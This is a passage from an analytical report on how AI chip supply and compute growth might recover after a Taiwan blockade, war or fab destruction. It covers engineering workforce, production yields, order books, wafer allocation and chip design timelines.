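A small group of experienced engineers can make a difference. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC research manager, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, which then brought a 14 nm process into production slightly ahead of TSMC's equivalent. He moved to SMIC in 2017, and the company was making 7 nm chips within about five years. How much he contributed is hard to know, because both companies already had large engineering teams. He also joined fabs that were already running, which evacuees could not count on.

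The speed of recovery would also depend on how many trained workers were evacuated. TSMC expected its first three Arizona fabs to employ about 6,000 people, or 2,000 each. Replacing Taiwan's leading-edge capacity would take about 15 fabs with the planned output of the first Arizona fab, and therefore about 30,000 people. If a trained workforce could double each year by teaching newcomers, 3,000 evacuees would grow into a workforce of 30,000 in a little over three years, about when the first new buildings would be ready. With only 300 evacuees, this would take nearly seven years, and the shortage of people would probably delay recovery more than the shortage of buildings.

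The doubling time is a guess, and training could easily be slower. TSMC sent hundreds of American recruits for its first Arizona fab to learn in Tainan, which would not be possible in the destroyed case. Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade or more is most plausible if almost no experienced engineers get out of Taiwan. It looks too pessimistic if several thousand do, or if TSMC has already trained enough people abroad.

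### Recent ramps

Companies rarely publish yields, and most reported figures come from executives with something to sell or from unnamed people in the press.

| Ramp | Reported yield | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, 4 nm | About 4 percentage points above comparable Taiwanese fabs, late 2024 | A TSMC executive |
| Samsung 3 nm | About 50%, mid-2025 | South Korean press, unnamed sources |
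| Samsung 2 nm | About 30% in early 2025, 50–60% late in the year | South Korean press, unnamed sources |
| Intel 18A | About 5% in late 2024, 10% in mid-2025 | Reuters, unnamed sources; disputed by Intel |

*The figures are for different chips, so a higher yield does not always mean fewer defects.*

The Arizona result is the most encouraging. Rick Cassidy, then head of TSMC's American business, made the comparison with Taiwan on a webinar in October 2024, and Fortune and other outlets reported it. He did not give the actual yield, and the fab was still making early production runs. If the claim is right, TSMC can copy a process to another continent without losing yield. But by then it had been making chips in the 5 nm family for more than four years, and Arizona had experienced Taiwanese engineers on site who could consult colleagues at working fabs in Taiwan. If those fabs were destroyed,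 a new plant would have much less help.

Samsung's 3 nm process shows how long a ramp can take when a strong company has to solve the problems itself. Samsung announced production in June 2022, but three years later the South Korean press put the yield at around half, compared with more than 90% for TSMC's 3 nm process. Samsung's 2 nm process has apparently improved faster. It uses the same new type of transistor as its 3 nm process, so what Samsung learned during the slow years at 3 nm may have helped at 2 nm, which fits Cabral and Leiblein's finding about the preceding generation.

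Reports about Intel's 18A process are harder to reconcile. In September 2024, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said 18A had fewer than 0.4 defects per cm². Intel's first main product on the process is the laptop chip Panther Lake. Its processor die is a little over 1 cm², so the simple formula gives a yield of at least about 60%. But Reuters reported in August 2025 that only about a tenth of the Panther Lake chips met Intel's specifications. Intel's finance chief said yields were better than that, and KeyBanc analysts had put them at 55% a month earlier.

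These figures could all be accurate if they measure different things. The formula counts only dies ruined by random defects. A die without defects can still be too slow or use too much power to sell, and an early process often produces many such dies. In October 2025 Intel said its yields were good enough to meet supply but not yet good enough for normal profit margins. It has since begun volume production.

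Even at Gelsinger's figure of 0.4 defects per cm², only about 4% of 8 cm² AI dies with no spare units would work. Intel's progress with laptop chips is therefore weak evidence of how soon it could make large AI dies. Samsung's reported 2 nm yields are weak evidence too, because they are mostly for phone processors. If a 1 cm² phone die yields 55% because of random defects alone, the defect density is about 0.6 per cm², and fewer than one in a hundred 8 cm² dies would be free of defects. Designers could split an AI processor into several smaller dies and join them in the package, but that would require a new design and more packaging.

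### What would settle the matter

Defect densities for each fab, measured on the same test chip, would be much more useful than the yields companies now disclose. They would show how far Samsung and Intel are from being able to make large AI dies, and whether TSMC's Arizona fabs are as good as its fabs in Taiwan.

Two production ramps due in 2027 could also narrow the range of estimates. TSMC's second Arizona fab will make 3 nm chips, and if it matches Taiwanese yields with fewer engineers from Taiwan than the first fab needed, that would show that more of the know-how has moved abroad. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, has never made leading-edge chips but plans to start volume production at 2 nm in 2027, using technology from IBM. If it reaches good yields by 2029, a lost decade would look much less likely in the destroyed case.

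No company will idle a leading-edge fab for a year to learn how the shutdown affects it, but TSMC could run a cheaper test of how far its foreign fabs depend on Taiwan. For six months, engineers at an Arizona fab would diagnose every yield problem without consulting colleagues in Taiwan, and TSMC would compare the fab's defect density with that of a similar fab in Tainan.

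## Whether the orders and the money would still be there

A repaired fab with good yields adds compute only if buyers still want its chips and can pay for them. An outage delays some orders. For example, a cloud company that wanted 100,000 processors in 2027 buys them, or their successors, in 2028. Other orders are lost because the buyer has gone bankrupt, found a substitute or given up the project.

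Lost demand would probably do little harm in the first months after a restart. Suppose the flow of new compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year when a blockade stopped it for a year. If TSMC restarted at its old level, it could supply only 40% of what buyers would have wanted by then on the pre-shock trend, so demand could fall 60% below trend before any chips went unsold. After a two-year outage, demand could fall 84% below trend. The harm would come later, when TSMC and its suppliers had to decide whether to pay for new fabs, which take three to five years to reach full output.

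Nvidia has already lost a large group of customers suddenly. In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia sold mainly in China. Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchases it had already committed to. Most of that demand has not come back. In the quarter to July 2026, sales to China of data-centre chips from the H20's generation made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

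The loss did not leave TSMC's lines idle, however. CNAS reports that when sales of another chip to China, the H200, stalled, Nvidia moved that chip's TSMC capacity in March 2026 to its new Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. One buyer's demand can disappear without reducing the world's compute flow, as long as other buyers are waiting.

### What the order books contain

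Nvidia discloses more about its own purchase commitments than about its customers' commitments to buy from it. At the end of October 2026, it had agreed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Most of the latest increase came from multiyear memory contracts.

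| When the purchases fall due | As of July 2026 | As of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 (to January 2027) | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 (to January 2028) | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| Later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

*Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments.*

In its filing for the quarter to July, Nvidia said it could cancel, reschedule or adjust some of these commitments, possibly at a cost, until it placed firm orders. It also warned investors that it might be unable to reduce its commitments if demand fell. It did not say how much of the total was flexible.

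Nvidia forecasts that its revenue will grow about 75% in fiscal 2028, to roughly $740 billion if the current quarter goes as planned. At the 72–73% gross margin it expects, making those goods would cost between $200 billion and $208 billion, close to the $203 billion of purchases due that year. Nvidia therefore seems to have arranged supplies for about as much as it hopes to sell, although some of those parts will go into later products.

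It is harder to tell how firmly customers are committed. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is absorbing higher costs to honour purchase orders at the prices already agreed. But Nvidia warns that customers may postpone purchases if they lack data centres or capital. Customers that pay after delivery also have no deposit to lose by cancelling. Nvidia gave certain investment-grade customers longer to pay for large orders, which raised its average wait for payment from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter.

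Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, said in December 2025 that it had $73 billion of AI orders to deliver over the next 18 months. That figure is probably out of date because TPU output has grown so much since then. TSMC does not publish a comparable total. Its 2 nm lines are booked through 2028, but customers have not necessarily paid for that capacity. The bookings also leave out demand that TSMC turned away. According to CNAS, TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

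If a blockade began in January 2027 and lasted a year, more than half of Nvidia's supply commitments would fall due while it had hardly any new AI chips to sell. At the end of July 2026, Nvidia held $56.6 billion in cash and liquid securities and another $42.8 billion in shares of listed companies. It would not normally have to pay Taiwanese suppliers for goods they could not deliver. But it might still have to pay memory makers in South Korea and the United States, which could still deliver, because contracts more often excuse a seller that cannot deliver because of war than a buyer that no longer needs the goods.

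Nvidia would presumably have to borrow heavily or renegotiate. Memory makers would have a reason to keep building fabs during the blockade if Nvidia continued to pay, but they would probably stop if it could cancel cheaply.

### Double ordering and the shortage of 2020–2023

A long order book can also exaggerate what buyers need. Suppose customers need 100 wafers, a fab can make only 60, and it divides them in proportion to orders. A customer who needs 10 gets six. If that customer alone raises its order to 18, it gets 10. But if everyone raises their orders by the same proportion, orders rise to 180 and the customer is back to six. Orders are now three times what the fab can make. If it expands to 100 wafers, customers get all they need and cancel their orders for the other 80. Buyers can also inflate orders by placing the same order with two suppliers and cancelling the slower one.

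Something similar happened to carmakers during the pandemic. They cancelled chip orders in early 2020 because they expected a slump, and when sales recovered, chipmakers had already given their capacity to other customers. Carmakers were left with cars they couldn't finish because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. In September 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cost the car industry $210 billion that year and reduce production by 7.7 million vehicles.

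Carmakers later made up very little of the lost production. The industry body OICA counted about 92 million vehicles made worldwide in 2019, 80 million in 2021, 85 million in 2022, and between 92 and 94 million in each of the next two years. Compared with the 2019 level, the industry made about 19 million fewer vehicles in 2021 and 2022 and fewer than 2 million extra in 2023 and 2024. The chip shortage was not the only cause, since the pandemic also closed factories and rising interest rates later discouraged buyers.

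Many drivers kept their old cars. Someone who usually replaces a car every 12 years but once waits 14 will also buy the next one two years later than they otherwise would have, so the industry never gets the lost sale back. In the terms used for AI compute, this is a fixed delay. But AI companies are mostly adding chips, not replacing them, so a laboratory that wanted ten times as much compute by 2029 may still want it after a year's shortage, and may buy faster to get there.

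The glut that followed is the more worrying precedent. Chipmakers expanded, found that customers had placed duplicate orders, and were left with idle capacity and heavy losses. World chip sales fell by about 8% in 2023. Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion in the quarter to July 2022, when demand for gaming cards collapsed, but within a year its AI chips were scarce. A surplus of one kind of chip can coincide with a shortage of another, but chipmakers' caution after the glut slowed investment in both.

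A Taiwan outage would encourage even more double ordering. AI companies could order from TSMC, Samsung and Intel at once and see which delivered first. Carmakers lost their place in the queue by cancelling early, and few buyers would repeat that mistake. By the time TSMC reopened, its order book might be enormous but almost useless as a guide to how many fabs to build. TSMC could ask for deposits or binding long-term contracts, which would expose duplicate orders but favour the richest buyers.

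Some evidence suggests that most of today's AI orders are for chips that companies need. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin systems to work within about a month, which they would have no reason to do if they were stockpiling chips they did not need. CNAS also found that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, whereas idle chips would normally push rental prices down.

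Some orders for chips due in 2028 may still be duplicates. TSMC makes both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, so if an AI company plans to buy both but needs only one, TSMC may receive two requests for wafers. Asked whether AI demand was real, TSMC's chief executive, Wei, said, "I'm also very nervous about it."

### What a war would cost

The main published estimates of the economic cost of a Taiwan war come from Bloomberg Economics and the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics put the cost at about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output. Its model combined the loss of Taiwanese chips with disrupted shipping, sanctions and tariffs, and falling financial markets. The institute, on its website Vision of Humanity, also gives $10 trillion for a full-scale conflict. It does not explain how it reached that figure, so its estimate may not be independent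 of Bloomberg's.

| Estimate | World | Taiwan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War (Bloomberg Economics) | −10% | −40% | −17% | −7% |
| Blockade (Bloomberg Economics) | −5% | −12% | −9% | −3% |
| Blockade (Institute for Economics and Peace) | −2.8% | Nearly −40% | −7% | Not given |

*Estimated change in economic output in the first year.*

The blockade estimates disagree, with the institute expecting far more damage to Taiwan but much less to the world. Of the $2.7 trillion global loss it estimates, $1.6 trillion falls on China and Taiwan. The remaining $1.1 trillion is about 1.4% of the rest of the world's output. That would be serious, but large American companies could survive it. A 7% fall in American output, as in Bloomberg's war case, would be much deeper than the recession after the 2008 financial crisis.

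These estimates probably leave out much of the effect on AI. Bloomberg published its estimate before most of the growth in AI spending, and the institute says little about its method. Neither gives a separate figure for a collapse in AI investment. Such a collapse could deepen the recession and would directly reduce the money available for chips.

### The case for a collapse in AI investment

*The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, a Financial Times column that the Straits Times republished in 2026, predicts that any serious disruption to leading-edge chips would bring the American AI boom "screeching to a halt" and hurt stock markets because they depend so heavily on AI. In January 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a blockade or the destruction of Taiwan's chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse".

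The first part of the prediction is almost true by definition, because companies cannot spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips that nobody is making. But that kind of halt leaves buyers with cash they could spend later. The boom would fail to resume after the fabs reopened only if something also damaged buyers' finances or their belief in AI.

The weaker buyers are the most likely to fail. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud companies provided 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The other 44% came from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, presented a similar split in August as an answer to those who see an AI bubble. A broad customer base protects Nvidia if one of the largest cloud companies cuts its budget, but it could be a weakness after a war. Nvidia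 says that AI clouds and model makers have plenty of demand but cannot yet borrow on the terms available to the strongest companies.

Nvidia has been helping these customers pay. It has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an Ohio data-centre campus that OpenAI will use. It has also promised some AI clouds that it will rent computing capacity they cannot sell to others. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia has announced investments of nearly $50 billion in the leading AI laboratories and is working with private investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. But those fundraising arrangements are preliminary, and Nvidia warns they may never become binding.

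During an outage, much of this support could fail at once. Nvidia would have little to sell, so it could not keep rescuing its customers, and AI clouds might owe rent on buildings with no chips in them. If some defaulted, lenders would become reluctant to finance the others. The length of the outage would matter too, as the Ohio guarantees show. They take effect in stages, and the first data centre is due in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. That building might open just as chips became available again if a blockade lasted through 2027, but it could stand empty for years if Taiwan's fabs had been destroyed.

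### The case that scarcity would attract money

A shortage would hurt companies waiting for chips but help those that already owned them. How much it helped would depend on the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage by which customers cut their use of compute when its price rises 1%. If the compute stock falls to a share $s$ of trend and demand is otherwise unchanged, the rental price rises to

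$$p = s^{-1/\varepsilon}$$

times what it would have been. After a one-year halt at recent growth rates, $s$ is 40%.

| Price elasticity | Rent per chip, compared with trend | Total earnings of chip owners, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 1.0 times |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 0.6 times |

*Illustration for a compute stock at 40% of its pre-shock trend.*

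Nobody knows the elasticity for a shortage this severe. But in every row, each existing chip earns more than it would have without the shock. That would change only if the recession or a loss of faith in AI reduced demand at the old price by more than 60%. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own large numbers of chips, so they would collect much of the extra income and could use it to order more chips. AI laboratories that rent their compute would pay more.

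There are signs that users would pay more. According to CNAS, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, even as the company limited customers' use of its Claude models at busy times. In August Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, said that a lack of compute was limiting the leading laboratories' growth, according to Fortune. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the rents for old chips support her claim.

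Governments would be another source of money. Nvidia's revenue from sovereign AI (computing projects backed by national governments) more than tripled in a year, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*. A war would give armed forces a stronger reason to buy compute for intelligence, cyber operations and weapons, and give governments a reason to pay for fabs at home. Vision of Humanity suggests that the loss of Taiwan's fabs could eventually leave the United States, the European Union, South Korea and Japan stronger, because the emergency would push them to build faster.

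Governments could not easily replace private buyers. Five American companies planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, while the American defence budget is about $1 trillion. In a war, much of that budget would go on ships, missiles and fuel. A government could pay for a few very large military data centres, or promise to buy chips from a new fab if nobody else did, but restoring the old growth rate of AI compute would still take private money.

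The case for enough demand at restart is stronger than the case for enough investment afterwards. Suppose that after a one-year blockade the largest cloud companies still wanted all the chips they would have bought on trend, and every other Nvidia customer disappeared. Demand for Nvidia's chips would still be about 56% of trend, while supply would be 40% of trend. The largest cloud companies would have to cut their own orders by almost 30% before any chips went unsold. They also rent from AI clouds, so some of Nvidia's other customers are intermediaries for them.

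Fab investors, however, would need to expect demand to hold up for another five or ten years, after seeing a recession, a wave of defaults and probably many duplicate orders. If the blockade ended without a clear political settlement, they would also have to consider the risk of another. TSMC might refill its old lines within months but build new ones more slowly than before. The compute stock could then stay years behind trend even though every chip sold immediately.

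Money would be easiest to raise after an earthquake, which would do much less financial damage than a war because there would be no sanctions and investors would have little reason to fear a repeat. If the fabs had been destroyed, raising money would be hardest, because builders would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars years before the new fabs sold any chips.

### Who would get the restored wafers

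If only part of TSMC's capacity came back at first, AI companies could still get as many chips as before by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's 3–5 nm wafers in 2025. If 40% of the old capacity were working, 40 wafers would be made for every 100 before. AI would need 12 of those 40 to keep its old volume, raising its share from 12% to 30%. Phones, laptops and everything else would get 28 wafers instead of 88.

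This only restores the old volume. AI's wafer use more than doubled in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. If it would otherwise have doubled again during a one-year outage, AI would need about 60% of the reduced capacity to get back on trend. After a two-year outage, it would need 120%, which is impossible.

The example also works much less well for 3 nm, where AI already takes most of TSMC's wafers by SemiAnalysis's estimates.

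| Wafers | AI's share before the shock | Most AI could get if it took every wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm, 2025 | 12% | 333% of its old volume |
| 3 nm, 2026 | About 60% | 67% |
| 3 nm, 2027 | 86% | 47% |

*With 40% of the old wafer capacity working.*

So by 2027, AI could lose more than half its 3 nm supply even if phone makers got none. Designers could make up for part of the loss by going back to the older 5 nm lines. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Google's TPUv6 and Amazon's Trainium2 all use the 5 nm family, and Nvidia still sells Blackwell alongside Rubin. Those designs would give less computing power per wafer but would not need years of new engineering.

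Packaging and HBM offer even less room to outbid other buyers, because the same four companies already used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025. If only 40% of packaging capacity survived, AI chip output could reach at most about 44% of its old level, however many wafers there were. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports that Nvidia has arranged nearly $3 billion of packaging deals with Amkor and billions more in investment at SPIL. Amkor could help during an outage, but much of the investment at SPIL may be exposed to the same shock as TSMC.

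AI companies would probably outbid most phone makers, but perhaps not Apple. On SemiAnalysis's estimates, one 3 nm wafer yields about six Rubin GPUs. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment at the Ohio campus to include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150–200 billion, or $100,000–133,000 per GPU with the surrounding hardware. A wafer of Rubin GPUs would therefore support roughly $640,000–850,000 of sales. A wafer of phone processors might contain 540 working dies. If each die goes into a $900 phone, the wafer supports almost $490,000 of sales, but only about $110,000 if the phones cost $200.

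Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit, a much larger share than phone makers keep, so it could afford to bid more than these sales figures suggest. But CNAS reports that TSMC has been reserving capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand disappears. Long-term contracts also reserve some capacity, so other customers cannot buy it at any price.

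Carmakers need few leading-edge chips, but they have political support. In January 2021 the German economy minister asked Taiwan's government to help carmakers get chips, and TSMC promised to give them priority if it could. After a war, governments might ask TSMC to start by reopening the older fabs that serve carmakers, hospitals and power grids. Those fabs would compete with leading-edge ones for electricity, chemicals and repair crews, though they would not take 3 nm wafers from AI.

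Armed forces could get chips before other buyers. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of others at domestic plants, including TSMC's in Arizona. Military equipment uses only a small share of the world's chips, often older ones, so ordinary defence orders would take few AI wafers. A military that wanted its own large AI data centres would take more. Those chips would still count toward the world's compute stock, but commercial laboratories could not use them.

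### Evidence that would narrow the range

The next evidence of whether today's orders are real may come without a war. Wei said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. If customers keep their orders once supply catches up, most of today's backlog is real. If they cancel a large part of it within a few months and rents for older chips fall, many of those orders were duplicates.

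Nvidia and TSMC could answer some of the other questions now by publishing how much customers have prepaid, how much customers can cancel without a penalty, and what the contracts require if Taiwan cannot ship. Central banks could add a one-year halt in Taiwanese chip supply to the stress tests they run on large banks. The results would show how many AI clouds and data-centre owners could keep up their payments without new chips, and whether their lenders could still finance orders once supply returned.

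## What newer chip designs would add

Chip designers outside Taiwan could keep working while TSMC's fabs were shut. When production resumed, the fabs could make newer, faster designs, so some of the lost growth in compute would return without extra wafers.

This works only if engineers can finish a chip design without a fab, if the manufacturing process they designed it for is available when supply returns, and if design accounts for much of the improvement between generations. Each of these conditions is partly true.

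### From a design to a working chip

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a SemiAnalysis guide to chip-design software, divides chip development into 13 steps that take several years in all. Architects decide what the chip should do and how to allocate its area. Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves through the circuits on each clock cycle. Other engineers test this code in simulation, which takes up to 70% of the effort on some projects. Testing takes about half of project time according to the *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey by Siemens, which sells the testing software. Once the team freezes the code, software turns it into logic gates, places them on the die and wires them together. Getting from RTL to the first working chips typically takes about 18 months.

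The team then sends the finished layout to the fab, a step called tape-out. The fab makes masks from the layout, and the first chips come back 8–12 weeks later, or sooner if the designer pays for priority. Work before tape-out could continue during an outage because it needs engineers and computers, but the later steps need a fab.

Engineers can learn a lot about a new design before they have a physical chip. They load its RTL, the code that describes its logic, onto emulators, which are racks of programmable chips that imitate the design at about 50 MHz. That is fast enough to boot an operating system and test drivers months before the first chips arrive. But emulators check only the logic, so engineers can't use them to learn how hot the chip will run at full speed or what share of the dies will work.

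Testing the first manufactured version of a chip usually reveals mistakes. In 2026 only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that the first version was good enough to produce, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the long-run figure at around 30%, but Siemens changed how it recruited respondents in 2024, so the older figures are not strictly comparable. In the 2024 survey, the fall was especially large among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies (Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*).

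A small correction to a chip design changes only some of the metal wiring layers. For a large one, the team has to go back through testing and layout and usually needs a full new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars and adds months. Nvidia had to correct its Blackwell chip. In August 2024 it said it had changed a mask to improve yield, and large shipments began only around the end of that year.

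A design that exists only on file is therefore less useful at a restart than one already proven in silicon. Suppose a blockade begins in January 2027 and lasts two years. Most chips due in 2027 would have taped out before it began, so TSMC could start making them as soon as its lines were ready. Chips due in late 2028 might exist only as files. TSMC would need about three months to make the first samples, engineers perhaps three more to test them and correct the design, and TSMC another three to make the corrected version. Turning new wafers into saleable chips would take roughly another six months, so the newest design would reach customers in volume more than a year after the fabs reopened.

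TSMC's Arizona fabs could shorten the wait for newer chip designs. Before committing to a full design, designers often make test chips, which are small trial dies with a few critical circuits. The Arizona fabs could make these for their own processes, and even first samples of a complete AI chip, if someone outside Taiwan could supply the masks. A few hundred samples would not need Taiwan's packaging lines.

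AI tools are speeding up chip design, but they help much less with fabrication. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) notes that software suppliers advertise gains of up to 50-fold on selected tasks. In its central scenario for the next few years, a project from specification to fully tested chip takes only 32% less time, partly because AI speeds up fabrication by just 3%. The inputs are hypothetical, but fabrication time would limit the gain under any plausible assumptions. Faster tools would leave more finished designs waiting at the end of an outage, but most would be unproven.

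### Why a design belongs to one fab

The logic gates in a layout come from a standard cell library, a catalogue of small ready-made circuits designed for one manufacturing process. The fab supplies the library in a process design kit, with electrical models and layout rules that can fill more than 1,000 pages. Processes that share a name can still differ physically. For example, TSMC, Intel and Samsung space the transistors and wires of their "2 nm" processes differently, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*.

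A company that moves a chip to another fab can keep most of its RTL but has to redo the layout. It also has to replace purchased blocks such as memory interfaces, because suppliers adapt them to each process. Wong and colleagues say that changing the cell library causes more rework than any other part of a move.

Estimates of how long this takes vary widely. In *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture*, Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff modelled what would happen if Apple had to remake its A11 phone processor after TSMC stopped using the chip's original 10 nm process. Engineers would have to restart at the step that converts RTL into gates. For a processor die like those in AMD's Zen 2 chips, their model gives 3.6 weeks for layout and checking at 14 nm and 10.4 weeks at 7 nm, excluding fabrication and packaging. Ning and colleagues could not check these numbers because chip companies keep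 the necessary data secret. AI chips are far larger than these processors, but they repeat the same blocks many times, and engineers need to lay out each block only once.

Intel's 18A process suggests a longer wait. Wong and colleagues report that lead customers received an early design kit in March 2023, and that Intel released the final kit in July 2024 and launched its own first 18A processor in January 2026. Even Intel, which knows the process best, took 18 months to get from the final kit to a product. An AI company that began work at Samsung or Intel only after a shock would probably need 18 months to three years.

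Money would hardly be an obstacle, since a new large chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars to design and Nvidia takes in more than $100 billion a quarter. Engineers are scarcer. According to Wong and colleagues, chip complexity grows by roughly 50% a year and designers' productivity by only about 20%, so a team that prepares a second version of a chip has fewer people to work on the next generation.

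Apple's A9 shows that two versions of a chip can work well when a company plans them from the start. For the iPhone 6s in 2015, Samsung made the A9 on a 14 nm process with a 96 mm² die, and TSMC made it on a 16 nm process with a die of about 104.5 mm². Apple said battery life in ordinary use differed by only 2–3%, though some stress tests found a larger gap. But Apple had to pay for two layouts before launch, and it went back to a single manufacturer, TSMC, for the next chip. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is now trying a similar approach, with both Samsung and TSMC due to make its AI5 and AI6 chips.

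Intel developed Rocket Lake in circumstances closer to an emergency. It had designed a new processor core for its 10 nm process, but that process was late and could not supply enough fast desktop chips. Intel therefore redesigned the core for its older 14 nm process and launched the result in March 2021, about a year and a half after the original core reached laptops. Intel claimed up to 19% more work per clock cycle. But the core took up more space at 14 nm, so the top model had eight cores on a die of about 276 mm², compared with its predecessor's ten cores on about 206 mm².

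Eight cores that each do 19% more work do about as much as 9.5 of the old ones. Since the die was a third larger, computing power per unit of silicon fell by almost 30%. Some of the extra area went to better graphics, so that figure overstates the loss. Even so, Rocket Lake shows that a new design on an old process can make each core faster while reducing the total computing power from each wafer.

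### Where each generation's gains came from

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, breaks down his company's progress. He reports that the peak speed of a single chip at running AI models rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years, from the K20X to the B200, Nvidia's main Blackwell chip.

| Source of the gain | Gain | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 times | 41% |
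| Instructions that perform many operations at once | 12.5 times | 30% |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 times | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping some of the zeros in a model) | 2 times | 8% |
| More silicon in each chip | 2 times | 8% |

*Dally's estimates. The shares are calculated from logarithms.*

A halt in process development would slow AI chips more than manufacturing's 13% contribution in the table suggests. The two largest gains would be hard to repeat. Number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 4, and models lose accuracy quickly below that. The table also understates manufacturing's contribution, because most of the circuits behind the other gains would not have fit without denser transistors. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors on 561 mm², while the B200 has 208 billion on roughly 1,600 mm², about ten times as many per mm².

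Peak speed per chip is also the wrong measure when wafers are scarce, because a B200 uses about twice as much silicon as an H100. It joins two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print. Its 4-bit format doesn't raise its H100-equivalent count, because Epoch AI counts 8-bit arithmetic. A100 figures hosted by the ACM, a computing society, and Dally's slides, including an earlier set that covers the H100, allow a comparison per die. All these dies cover roughly 800 mm², so the gain per die is close to the gain per wafer.

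| Step | Process | 8-bit computing power per die | Memory bandwidth per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) to H100 (2022) | 7 nm to 4 nm | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| H100 (2022) to B200 (2024) | 4 nm to a refined 4 nm | 1.25 times | 1.3 times |

The generation that moved to a new process gained far more per die. Nvidia's published figures for Rubin, which moved to 3 nm, fit the same pattern. Rubin is about three and a half times as fast as the B200 in 8-bit arithmetic. Both have two large processor dies, though Rubin also has some smaller dies for input and output.

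The H100's gain came partly from a new process and partly from a higher power limit, 700 watts compared with 400 for the A100. The extra electricity accounts for about half of the improvement in logarithmic terms, and 8-bit arithmetic per watt rose only 1.8-fold.

Blackwell gives less reason to expect progress on an old manufacturing process. Hot Chips' *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) gives a version of the same breakdown that ends with the H100, with gains of 16-fold from number formats and 2.5-fold from manufacturing. The 2024 version raises those figures to 32-fold and threefold and adds a doubling of silicon. Those three changes explain almost all of Blackwell's fivefold gain over the H100. Without the smaller format and the second die, the gain is 1.25-fold per die, and manufacturing accounts for nearly all of it (1.2-fold). Blackwell Ultra, the mid-life update, raised 4-bit speed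 by about half on the same process but left 8-bit speed roughly unchanged.

Better packaging and faster memory improve chips without increasing peak computing power per wafer, the measure used here. Joining more dies lets a chip work on larger models without sending data over slower links. Faster memory helps a chip generate text, because the processor often waits for data to arrive from memory.

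### What could advance while Taiwan was cut off

Progress in number formats and architecture would slow least. Researchers can test a new format's accuracy on existing chips, even if those chips don't run it any faster. An outage might still interrupt some design work, because Google and Amazon also use Taiwanese firms such as MediaTek and Alchip for it.

Memory companies could keep improving HBM in South Korea and the United States, except where they depend on TSMC for base dies. Intel could develop its own advanced packaging, while work on CoWoS would stall along with TSMC's other research in Taiwan.

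Process development would be hit hardest. TSMC develops its new processes in and around Hsinchu, where its engineers learn by running thousands of wafers. In the blocked case they would soon run short of materials and parts, and in the destroyed case they would have no fab. Samsung and Intel could continue developing their own processes, but the improvements would mainly help companies that had designed chips for those processes.

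After a blockade, TSMC's 2 nm production lines would still be there, and designers would already have the final design kit. Early kits for the next process rest on simulations or a few test chips, and Wong and colleagues say that complete measurements from silicon come only with a late version. If TSMC could not run the wafers needed for those measurements, designers could not finish chips for that process. A two-year blockade might therefore delay the first generation of new chips very little and the one after it by about two years.

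### An outage that spans two generations

Suppose, for example, that AI chip supply had stopped when Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and resumed about four and a half years later, when Blackwell was due. Assume TSMC then made as many wafers as before, with the same yield.

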